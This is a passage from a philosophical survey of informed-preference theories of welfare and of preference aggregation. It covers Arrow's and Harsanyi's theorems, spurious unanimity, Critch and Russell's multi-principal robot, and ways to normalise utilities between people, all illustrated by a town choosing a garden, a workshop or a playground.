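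Norlin and Murphy (1999) would require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options, and thinks Rosati might accept an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. Murphy suggests that a more modest condition might escape the objections. Bernard Williams, in his work on reasons for action, had already required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis had required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. These conditions avoid the need for an impossible adviser, though Williams's would not correct the man who has never tasted pineapple.

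### Advice from a stranger

Even if the adviser is possible, the person he advises may not care what he wants. Rosati holds that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has little empathy. To understand how her friends feel, her adviser must have the empathy she lacks. He may therefore want her to be kinder, but this may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate would not be moved to order chocolate pie by the thought of an imaginary version of herself who is obsessed with it.

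According to Shemmer, Rosati is not certain how much this proves. She accepts that the informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led someone to seek a better-informed view. But she worries that so much information and experience could worsen a person's character, and that the informed self might then recommend things for repugnant reasons.

Rosati also argues that a full-information theory identifies a person with her current motives, although these may conflict with her ideal of the kind of person she wants to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motives too. The woman in Norlin's example might dislike her bluntness and wish she noticed more. Her adviser's preference would then match an ideal she already has. If she had no such ideal, Beaulieu's reply would not show why the advice should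 matter to her.

In his 2009 article, Sobel argues that ordinary people rarely find their informed desires alien. Visitors to a town ask residents which restaurants are good, and it would be strange not to ask for fear of acquiring alien desires. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, the flavour suits him even though he doesn't want it now. This argument is convincing when new information leaves the rest of a person's character in place, but it doesn't answer Rosati's worry about an adviser who has lived hundreds of other lives.

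### Why a subjectivist should idealise

Most defenders of these tests are subjectivists about welfare, who hold that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles them to set her actual desires aside. He compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be correct, and nobody would have a reason to charge it.

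By the same reasoning, improving a person's desires makes sense if they are meant to detect an independent fact about her good. The subjectivist denies that there is such a fact, so Enoch presents him with a dilemma. Actual desires give implausible results in cases like the sweetheart's, but the subjectivist seems able to justify using idealised desires only by assuming the independent facts he rejects. Better results alone don't justify idealisation, because many different theories could fit the same verdicts. Enoch exempts theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many defenders of idealisation have done so.

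Sobel answers that the independent fact to get right is what the options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester will have her cleanse her palate between samples, vary their order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester needn't know or care which flavour she will prefer. These precautions ensure that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. They don't assume that one flavour is her favourite regardless of how she responds.

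In the same way, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants him as she falsely imagines him. If her welfare depends on getting what she wants, a subjectivist has a reason within his own theory to ask whether the marriage she would get is the one she wants. Sobel admits that people can desire things they are mistaken about, but he claims that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object.

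Donald Hubin offers subjectivists a way to rely on actual desires. He counts what people want for its own sake and uses information only to correct their beliefs about how to get it. If the bride is disappointed by her marriage, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. Perhaps she wanted lasting companionship. Hubin's approach is harder to apply when experience would give someone a new end, such as a man who would come to love birds only after years of watching them.

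In his answer to Enoch, Sobel says that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast the options, but his own example of the first kiss suggests that no adviser could accurately forecast all of them. In 2009 he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, but acknowledged that he had not answered every serious objection to them.

### Informed preferences as evidence

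In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. They deny that satisfying preferences is itself what makes a life go well. They wanted to defend cost-benefit analysis, in which economists estimate the benefits of a policy from what people would pay for it. On their view, economists can do this without adopting any philosophical theory of welfare.

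The evidential view easily answers Enoch's question. We correct preferences to make them more reliable evidence of a person's good, just as we charge a watch's battery so that it keeps accurate time. The view doesn't require an adviser who has lived every life, because a person's judgment can be reliable without her knowing everything. It also explains why a preference based on altruism may be weak evidence of a person's own good, even when she is perfectly informed.

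The main criticism of the evidential view is that we can't tell whether preferences are reliable evidence of a person's interests without some idea of what those interests are. To say that a woman is a good judge of her own interests, an economist has to know something about them apart from her preferences. Defenders can answer that people know a great deal about what is good or bad for someone without a theory of welfare. Nearly everyone agrees that chronic pain and loneliness are bad for people, and that someone who regrets most of her purchases is a poor judge of what to buy.

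Treating preferences as evidence of a person's good is enough for many policies, but it is weakest where theories of welfare disagree. If a woman refuses to enter Nozick's experience machine, a hedonist may think she has misjudged her interests, while someone who values achievement will think she has judged them well. Whether her preference is good evidence depends on which of them is right. The evidential view also gives up some of the deference that made preference theories attractive, since better evidence about a person's good could outweigh even her informed wishes.

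### Correcting Cal

Once Cal knows that there will be no lathe, the strength of his preference for the workshop falls from 6 to 1. Ben's stays at 6, so the workshop's total falls from 12 to 7. The garden wins because its total is still 10, from Ann.

Nearly all these writers could accept this correction. Cal wants the workshop as a means of turning wood, so even Hubin, who would leave Cal's ends alone, can correct his belief about the means. Hausman and McPherson could say that Cal's original 6 was poor evidence of how much the workshop would benefit him. The writers would disagree if Cal had never gardened but would come to love it after a season. A full-information theorist would then count a desire to garden that Cal doesn't have, while someone who only removed his false beliefs would not.

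Somebody in the town has to decide whether the correction is right. A council clerk can check whether the plans include a lathe, but she can't learn from them how much of Cal's enthusiasm depends on it. She could start by showing Cal the plans and asking him again. His answer is good evidence, though he might be too embarrassed to change his mind in front of Ben. She could also look at his past behavior. If Cal went once to a workshop without a lathe in the next town and never returned, this supports the lower figure.

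She doesn't need to establish that the figure is exactly 1. The workshop would beat the garden only if Cal's informed desire were stronger than 4, and at 4 the two would tie. But if his informed desire had no exact strength, and could be anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how he imagined the workshop, the workshop's total could be anywhere from 7 to 11, and facts about what Cal would want would not settle which option wins.

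If Cal were away and the clerk had to estimate his informed preference, she might mistake her own preference for his. If she favours the garden, she also has a motive to examine Cal's beliefs closely and leave Ann's alone, though Ann may be wrong about how much sun the plot gets. It would be fairer to give all the residents the plans and a report on the site before asking how strongly they prefer each option. Cal could then lower his own figure without anyone overruling him. The residents still wouldn't know what they could learn only by using a garden or a workshop for several years, and the town has to choose before then.

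## Combining many preferences into one ranking

Once the residents have seen the plans, someone proposes a playground as a third use for the vacant plot. The clerk also now doubts the points in her table, since she can't show that one of Ann's points stands for as much as one of Ben's. So she asks the residents only to rank the three options. Dee has moved away and doesn't reply.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
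|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Garden | Playground | Workshop |
| Ben | Workshop | Garden | Playground |
| Cal | Playground | Workshop | Garden |

The clerk takes the options two at a time and counts how many residents prefer each. Ben and Cal prefer the workshop to the garden, Ann and Ben prefer the garden to the playground, and Ann and Cal prefer the playground to the workshop. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the group has no best option, although every resident has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

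A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the town first votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote will win. For example, if the first vote is between the garden and the workshop, the workshop wins and then loses to the playground.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is much more general. He did not examine voting methods one by one, but listed conditions that a good method might have to meet and asked which methods meet them all. His procedure receives a ranking of the same options from each person, with ties allowed, and produces a single social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

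- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.
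- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if nobody changes how they rank two options against each other, the social ranking of those two doesn't change either.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting between pairs of options fails only the second condition.

The procedure uses only rankings, which don't show how strong anyone's preferences are. If Ann longs for the garden and Ben barely cares, their rankings look the same as they would if Ben longed for the workshop and Ann barely cared. Arrow left out strength because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

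Rankings also omit how well off people are. Suppose Paul is poor, Peter is rich, and the town could transfer money from Peter to Paul. Paul prefers the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would be the same. Someone who knew only those preferences could not tell whether the transfer takes money from the rich man or the poor one.

### Why the conditions conflict

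One way to prove the theorem is to show that if a group's shared preference settles the ranking of one pair of options, it settles the ranking of every pair, and then that a single person always has this power.

Suppose Ann prefers the garden to the workshop, Ben and Cal prefer the workshop, and the social ranking puts the garden above the workshop. By independence, it must do so whenever the three rank those two options this way, wherever they put the playground. If Ann ranks the garden first, the workshop second and the playground third, while Ben and Cal both put the workshop first, the social ranking still puts the garden above the workshop. It also puts the workshop above the playground, because everyone does, so it must put the garden above the playground. This holds however Ben and Cal rank the garden against the playground, so Ann's preference for the garden over the playground prevails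 whatever they want. Similar steps extend her power to every other pair, which makes her a dictator. The same argument works for a group that prevails against everyone outside it.

By weak Pareto, all the residents together have this power. The rest of the proof shows that any group with the power contains a smaller group that has it too. Suppose Ann and Cal have it together, and look again at the rankings in the table. They both prefer the playground to the workshop, so the social ranking does too. It then has to place the garden somewhere:

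1. If it ranks the garden at least as high as the playground, it ranks the garden above the workshop. Only Ann prefers the garden to the workshop, so she has got her way against both of the others.
2. If it ranks the garden below the playground, Cal has got his way against both of the others, because only he prefers the playground to the garden.

Either way, one person has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of alternatives, and by the earlier argument that person is a dictator. The same reasoning reduces larger groups one step at a time. Condorcet's cycle therefore matters beyond majority voting, because the general proof uses the same pattern of rankings.

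### Giving up one of the conditions

Unrestricted domain is unnecessary if people's preferences have enough in common. Suppose the town had already chosen a garden and was voting on how much to spend. Each resident might have a favourite budget and like others less the further they were above or below it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The three uses of the plot don't fit this pattern, because each is somebody's last choice. If they lay along a line like the budgets, the middle one would be nobody's last choice. Talking might help, and the encyclopedia cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern.

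Weakening social ordering helps less. Sen showed that the other conditions are compatible if only strict social preference, not ties, has to be transitive. But Allan Gibbard proved that every procedure meeting these weaker requirements gives each member of some group a veto. If the group includes everyone, the town can rank one option above another only when nobody objects, so it would have to declare the garden, workshop and playground tied.

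A procedure without weak Pareto could impose a ranking fixed in advance, whatever people wanted. Nobody recommends this, but Sen found that weak Pareto can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves, which is a reason to doubt it. Few writers want to give up nondictatorship.

Independence is easier to question. Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking and adds them up. With four options, a first choice earns four points, a second choice three, and so on. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom of his list, B drops to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. The method therefore violates independence. It also means a voter could gain by lying, an objection Borda reportedly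 answered by saying that his method was for honest people.

Independence offers some protection against such tactics, but it also excludes information that seems relevant. Gerry Mackie points out that it would require a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 American election to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, another candidate. A voter who ranks Gore first, Nader second and Bush last may prefer Gore to Bush more strongly than one who ranks Gore first, Bush second and Nader last, though the rankings are only weak evidence of this.

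Another option is to keep versions of all five conditions but ask people for more than a ranking. If an odd number of voters grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, ranking the options by their median grades satisfies all the conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the method depends on a shared understanding of the grades. If "good" from Ann might mean the same as "acceptable" from Ben, the impossibility result applies again.

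Strength of preference alone doesn't solve the problem either. Sen allowed each person to submit a cardinal utility function and proved that the impossibility remains unless the procedure can also compare utilities across people. Gambles would not be enough for the clerk, because each resident's results would be on a separate scale.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By 1955, many economists had abandoned the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. Abram Bergson had suggested replacing the sum with a function of any form, chosen according to one's own values. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that the choice is much less free than Bergson suggested, at least for someone who has to evaluate risky prospects.

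His theorem concerns lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various outcomes with probabilities on which everyone agrees. It also involves a social observer, who ranks lotteries from the point of view of the whole group. The assumptions are:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so a utility function U represents them.
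3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is indifferent too.

The axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive, and to meet two conditions on gambles. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. Independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's independence condition, means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers any gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in A's place.

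From these assumptions it follows that there are fixed weights for which

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

holds for every outcome, apart from a constant that disappears if we choose the zero points suitably. The third assumption is Pareto indifference, which by itself allows some weights to be zero or negative. To make them all positive, we can add the strong Pareto principle, which requires the observer to prefer one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, but later writers have proved the result in several ways.

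An example with only Ann and Ben shows how the proof works. Their utilities from four uses of the plot are as follows, each on that person's own scale.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plot | 0 | 0 |
| Garden | 1 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0 | 1 |
| Garden with a tool shed | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The observer assigns 0 to the empty plot, 4 to the garden and 6 to the workshop. We can find what she must assign to the garden with a shed by comparing two lotteries. The first lottery, an even chance of the garden with a shed or the empty plot, is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.25 to Ben. The second gives a 30 per cent chance of the garden, a 25 per cent chance of the workshop and a 45 per cent chance of the empty plot, and is worth the same to each of them as the first.

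Since Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the lotteries, the observer must be too. She values the second at 0.3 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.7. The first is worth half her value for the garden with a shed, so that value must be 5.4, which is the weighted sum 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5. Her values for the garden and the workshop are the weights on Ann's and Ben's utilities, and they determine her value for every other outcome.

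This leaves the observer little room to favour equality. A cramped shared plot might be worth 0.45 to each person. A coin toss between the garden and the workshop is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the toss, and by the strong Pareto principle the observer must prefer it too. She values the toss at the average of her values for the garden and the workshop, so she must rank at least one of them above the shared plot, even though each gives everything to one person.

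Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the observer shouldn't have to satisfy the independence axiom. If she values the garden and the workshop equally, the axiom implies that she can't prefer tossing a coin to simply giving Ann the garden. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi could reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome, so winning a garden by a toss differs from receiving it by favour. This reply is consistent with the axiom, but the utilities would then have to include the value of fairness, which Ann and Ben may not care about at all.

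*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an observer who violates the Pareto principle only slightly must still use something close to a weighted sum.

### What the weighted sum leaves open

Harsanyi's result is consistent with Sen's finding that cardinal utilities don't help without comparisons between people, because the two concern different problems. Arrow and Sen wanted one procedure that would work whatever people turned out to prefer. Harsanyi took a single set of preferences as given and showed what form the observer's values must take. His theorem doesn't determine what weight the observer should give Ann if her preferences change.

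The theorem doesn't determine today's weights either. An observer who assigned 1 to the garden and 100 to the workshop would satisfy every assumption. The weights 4 and 6 don't show that she cares more about Ben than about Ann, because the scale for each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, Ann's weight falls from 4 to 0.4 and the observer's ranking of outcomes stays the same. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that one can absorb the weights into the utility functions and write the result as a plain sum. We would again need a common scale to say that the observer treats people equally. Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, in which an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, also requires comparisons between people.

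Sen and Weymark's doubt about gambles is more fundamental, because it implies that the Uᵢ, which are affected by people's attitudes to risk, may not measure welfare. Suppose we measured welfare in some other way and found that each person's utility was the square root of her welfare. A person would then be indifferent between a welfare level of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0, since the first has utility 5 and the second has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

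Suppose the observer gives equal weight to the utilities of two such people and adds them up. If both have welfare 25, the sum is 5 + 5 = 10. If one has 100 and the other has nothing, the sum is 10 + 0 = 10. The observer is indifferent, although total welfare is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions, and her formula is a sum, but she isn't a utilitarian about welfare. On this view, the theorem shows how we can write down the observer's ranking but gives no reason to think that what is good for society is the total of what is good for its members.

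Other writers give the theorem more ethical weight. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare took the adding of welfare for granted, and that Harsanyi finally supplied compelling arguments for it. According to the obituary *Philippe Mongin*, Mongin and Marc Fleurbaey also defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in a 2016 paper.

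A preference-satisfaction theorist can also reply that the objection assumes we can make sense of a quantity of welfare apart from preferences between gambles. A hedonist can do this, since she might measure pleasure directly. But if welfare just is the satisfaction of preferences, we need some measure of how strong a preference is, and choices under risk provide the best-developed one available. The objection is therefore less damaging to a preference theory than to hedonism. Still, the reply may not fully answer Sen and Weymark. Two people may seem to want a garden equally, though one hates taking chances and the other enjoys it. Measuring utility by their choices under risk would then give them different utilities for the options in between.

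### When people agree for conflicting reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In the decision theorist Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, each person uses her own probabilities, and the Pareto principle is much harder to defend.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen may fight, and if they do, one will die. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. Each also thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1. Since this is more than 0, both prefer to fight, and by the Pareto principle society should prefer that they do.

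But if society adds their utilities with equal weights, the total is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so it can rank the duel below no duel without judging which man is the better shot. The Pareto principle led to a weighted sum when people agreed about probabilities, but here it contradicts the sum.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have incompatible reasons for it. His example is a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and would welcome that. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives an international organisation no reason to fund the bridge, because a shared preference isn't a reason by itself and the citizens' actual reasons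 conflict.

He had also proved that the problem is general. If the individuals and the observer all follow Savage's theory, and the individuals differ in both beliefs and values, the observer can satisfy the weak Pareto principle only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No such observer can satisfy the strong principle.

Arrow wrote that only a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want" could justify rejecting the Pareto principle. Mongin's proposal is less drastic. He says only that people's agreement doesn't settle the matter, not that the observer should oppose what everyone wants. Gilboa and his co-authors likewise don't claim that society should stop the duel. An informed-preference theorist might add that the gentlemen can't both be right, since their chances of winning can't add up to 170 per cent. Learning the truth about their marksmanship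 would change at least one man's preference, much as learning about the lathe changed Cal's.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest applying the Pareto principle only to prospects whose probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a toss of a fair coin. They prove that an observer satisfies this restricted principle, in its indifference form, exactly when her utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and her probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The observer can therefore average, provided she combines values and beliefs separately. In the duel, she might put each man's chance of winning at 50 per cent.

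Averaging beliefs has its own problems, however, as Mongin shows with an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who saw neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew white will answer 10 per cent, since the other person would have to have drawn white too, and someone who drew black will answer 90 per cent. If both answer 10 per cent, the average is also 10 per cent. But the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly two, which is even. Agreement about a probability can therefore mislead an observer when people have different evidence. If the two people told each other their answers, both would work this out and change their minds.

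### Serving people who make different predictions

People making a contract may want an agreement that each of them considers good, even if their unanimity is spurious and an observer would not endorse their reasons. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for several people with different beliefs. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, by each person's own estimate.

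In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns utility 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

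A robot that maximised a weighted sum with fixed weights couldn't carry out this policy. Unless two options tied, it would divide the cake the same way whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell also check the ties and show that no fixed weights let both people expect 27.

The general result is that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some initial weights, the agent does two things. It uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that person, and it multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned in advance to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she now counts nine times as much. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If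 they disagreed equally about a second, separate observation and Alice was right again, the ratio would be 81 to 1. If they had agreed on every probability, the ratio of their weights would never have changed, and Harsanyi's formula would follow as a special case.

Alice's preferences gain weight because her predictions were better, not because she needs or wants the cake more. Someone who wanted a procedure to promote welfare would find this odd. The sum of the two utilities is 40 if the robot cuts the cake in half and 30 if one person gets it all, so an observer with any single belief about the colour would choose to cut it. The bet, like the duel, appeals to both parties only because they disagree about the facts.

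It also fails a test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that trade based on different tastes is fine, because tastes can't be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that somebody is mistaken. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if a single belief, shared by everyone, could justify each person's preference. Alice would prefer the bet to half the cake only if she thought the chance of a red cake was at least two thirds, and Bob only if he thought it was at most one third, so no shared belief could justify both preferences.

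Critch and Russell care about what looks good to each party in advance partly because they hope that companies or countries will share a powerful system instead of racing to build rival ones. People are more likely to accept a shared system if each expects to do well from it. But Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and they don't address the case where the parties keep some control over the system, which they leave for later work. If he kept some control, Bob might accept the policy while he expects a green cake and then try to get out of it when he sees a red one.

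## Comparing the strength of different people's desires

The clerk still can't show that one of Ann's points stands for as much as one of Ben's. She needs a way to compare the strength of their wishes before she can use her table of points again or tell whether the weights in Harsanyi's sum are fair.

### Why each person has a separate scale

People compare different people's gains and losses all the time. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a donor who spends five dollars to protect a child from malaria because he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. This is a unit comparison, a judgement about the size of gains and losses. A level comparison is a judgement about how well off people are, for example that an Oxford philosopher today is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. The clerk needs only unit comparisons to add up the welfare of a fixed group, but she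 would need level comparisons to favour whoever is worst off.

A hedonist might compare people's welfare by looking for similar states in their brains, and an objective-list theorist by looking at their circumstances. A preference-satisfaction theorist can use only each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. In the table, the clerk adds up Ann's and Ben's utilities for three uses of the plot, then multiplies Ann's utilities by 0.4 and adds again.

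| Option | Ann | Ben | Total | Ann × 0.4 | Ben | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Garden with a tool shed | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2.4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Workshop | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The order of the totals has reversed, though Ann's preferences are the same. On her original numbers, she is indifferent between the garden with a shed and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the garden and a 40 per cent chance of the workshop, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. On her new numbers she is still indifferent, because 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. None of her choices, even under risk, would show which column should be added to Ben's.

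Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, as saying that one might as well pretend to add "20 apples to 20 pears".

Some economists have compared desires by how much people would pay to satisfy them. If Ann would pay 100 dollars for the garden and Ben would pay 60 for the workshop, they would recommend the garden, because Ann could compensate Ben and still come out ahead. They claimed that this avoids comparing people's welfare. Greaves and Lederman reply that the method in effect assumes an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's welfare, however rich they are. If Ben is poor, his 60 dollars may reflect a stronger wish than Ann's 100.

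The economist Lionel Robbins thought an ethical assumption could provide a basis for comparing the strength of different people's desires. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he suggested assuming that everyone has an "equal capacity for satisfaction" in similar circumstances, but granted that economics couldn't establish this.

### Giving everyone the same range

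One way to make people's scales equal is to give each person's worst option the value 0 and her best option the value 1. Any other option *x* then gets

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) ÷ (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by 0.4 no longer matters, because the 0.4 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) uses the name "relative utilitarianism" for the view that ranks options by the sum of these values. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* relates it to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins.

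With Dee left out and Cal informed about the lathe, the garden was beating the workshop by 10 points to 7, with 10 from Ann for the garden and 6 from Ben and 1 from Cal for the workshop. Range normalisation gives each resident's favourite 1 point and the other option 0, so the workshop now wins by 2 to 1. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote among those who have a preference. Cal's slight preference counts as much as Ann's strong one. The clerk also didn't need to tell him about the lathe, because his preference would have counted as 1 either way.

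With three options, the method does take account of strength. Ann's values are 1 for the garden, 0.6 for the garden with a shed and 0 for the workshop, while Ben's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The garden with a shed wins with a total of 1.1, compared with 1 for each of the others.

Normalisation also limits what people can gain by exaggerating. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that it stops someone from overshadowing everyone else by reporting enormous utilities. Ann can't help the garden by claiming that it is worth a million to her. But if Ben claimed that the garden with a shed is worth nothing to him, its total would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, leaving the garden and the workshop tied, and he would gain if the clerk broke ties in favour of the workshop. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about a similar problem with moral theories, notes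 that any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

A more serious worry is that one person may have more at stake than another. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman imagine that the choice of an ice-cream flavour affects Kate's welfare far more than John's. If the flavours are the only options, range normalisation treats the choice as equally important to both. Under the same rule, sparing two people a short delay would rank above saving a third person's leg, if those were the only two options.

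Applying the rule separately to each decision can also produce cycles. If the town compares the garden, the workshop and the playground two at a time, range normalisation agrees with the majority each time, so it reproduces Condorcet's cycle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* extends this result to every method that rescales people's utilities separately for each decision, whichever statistical property it equalises.

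A broader version of the rule measures each person's range from the worst thing that could happen to her to the best. Suppose the clerk's original points were accurate and each resident's full range was 1,000 points. The garden would get 0.010 from Ann, and the workshop would get 0.006 from Ben and 0.001 from Cal. The garden would win again, and it would matter that Cal had learned about the lathe. This version handles Kate's ice cream and the injured leg much better, but it requires a definite list of everything that could happen. Greaves and Lederman doubt that there is a privileged sense of "possible" precise enough to supply one.

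It is also unclear why the range is the right thing to equalise. Sen suggested that it would be just as fair to set each person's worst option at 0 and scale the others so that they add up to 1. Ann's 10, 6 and 0 would become about 0.63, 0.38 and 0, and Ben's 0, 3 and 6 would become 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The garden and the workshop, which tied under range normalisation, would now score 0.63 and 0.67 in total.

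*Statistical normalization methods* favours equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Suppose one voter finds half the options perfect and half terrible, while another finds one perfect, one terrible and the rest middling. Their utilities have the same range, but the first voter's differ more between most pairs of options, so she has more influence over most choices. Equalising the variance reduces this advantage. The paper derives equalising the variance from two formal accounts of giving everyone an equal say, whereas equalising the range follows from only one of them. This is a reason to equalise the variance when the aim is to share influence fairly, but it doesn't show that people with equal variance have equal amounts of welfare at stake.

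Hausman offered an argument for the range rule that doesn't appeal to fairness. According to *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied. Similarly, two people at the top must be equally well off. If their utilities are cardinal and have upper and lower limits, 0 and 1 are the only correct values for the ends of the scale.

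Hausman meant this partly as an argument against the preference theory. Suppose two women live equally pleasant lives, but one can imagine far greater bliss than the other. Her life ranks lower on her own scale, so the rule implies that she is worse off. Hausman thought the theory required the rule but found its results implausible, so he concluded that we have strong reason not to identify welfare with preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in a critical note with the same title, argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails. She adds that if a theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories also have difficulty meeting that requirement.

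### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi looked for a common scale in preferences about being other people. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena might also prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an extended preference. If she ranked every combination of person and situation, and gambles between them, she would have a single utility function that covered everyone.

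Harsanyi used this idea to describe an impartial observer, who chooses as if she had an equal chance of becoming each member of the group and would take on that person's tastes as well as his circumstances. Suppose the observer assigns these utilities:

| Being | If the town builds a garden | If the town builds a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 56 |
| Cal | 70 | 71 |
| Average | 60 | 59 |

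She prefers the garden because its average is higher. The gaps of 10, 6 and 1 are the same as on the clerk's original scale, but they are now comparable because they come from one person's preferences. The equal chances give each resident equal weight.

One objection is that extended preferences make no sense, because Makena knows she can't be Laurence. Matthew Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), treats a comparison between different people as a judgement about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this gives up the original aim of basing welfare comparisons on preferences rather than on beliefs about welfare. Alex Voorhoeve suggests asking what Makena would hope to learn about herself if amnesia had made her forget who she was.

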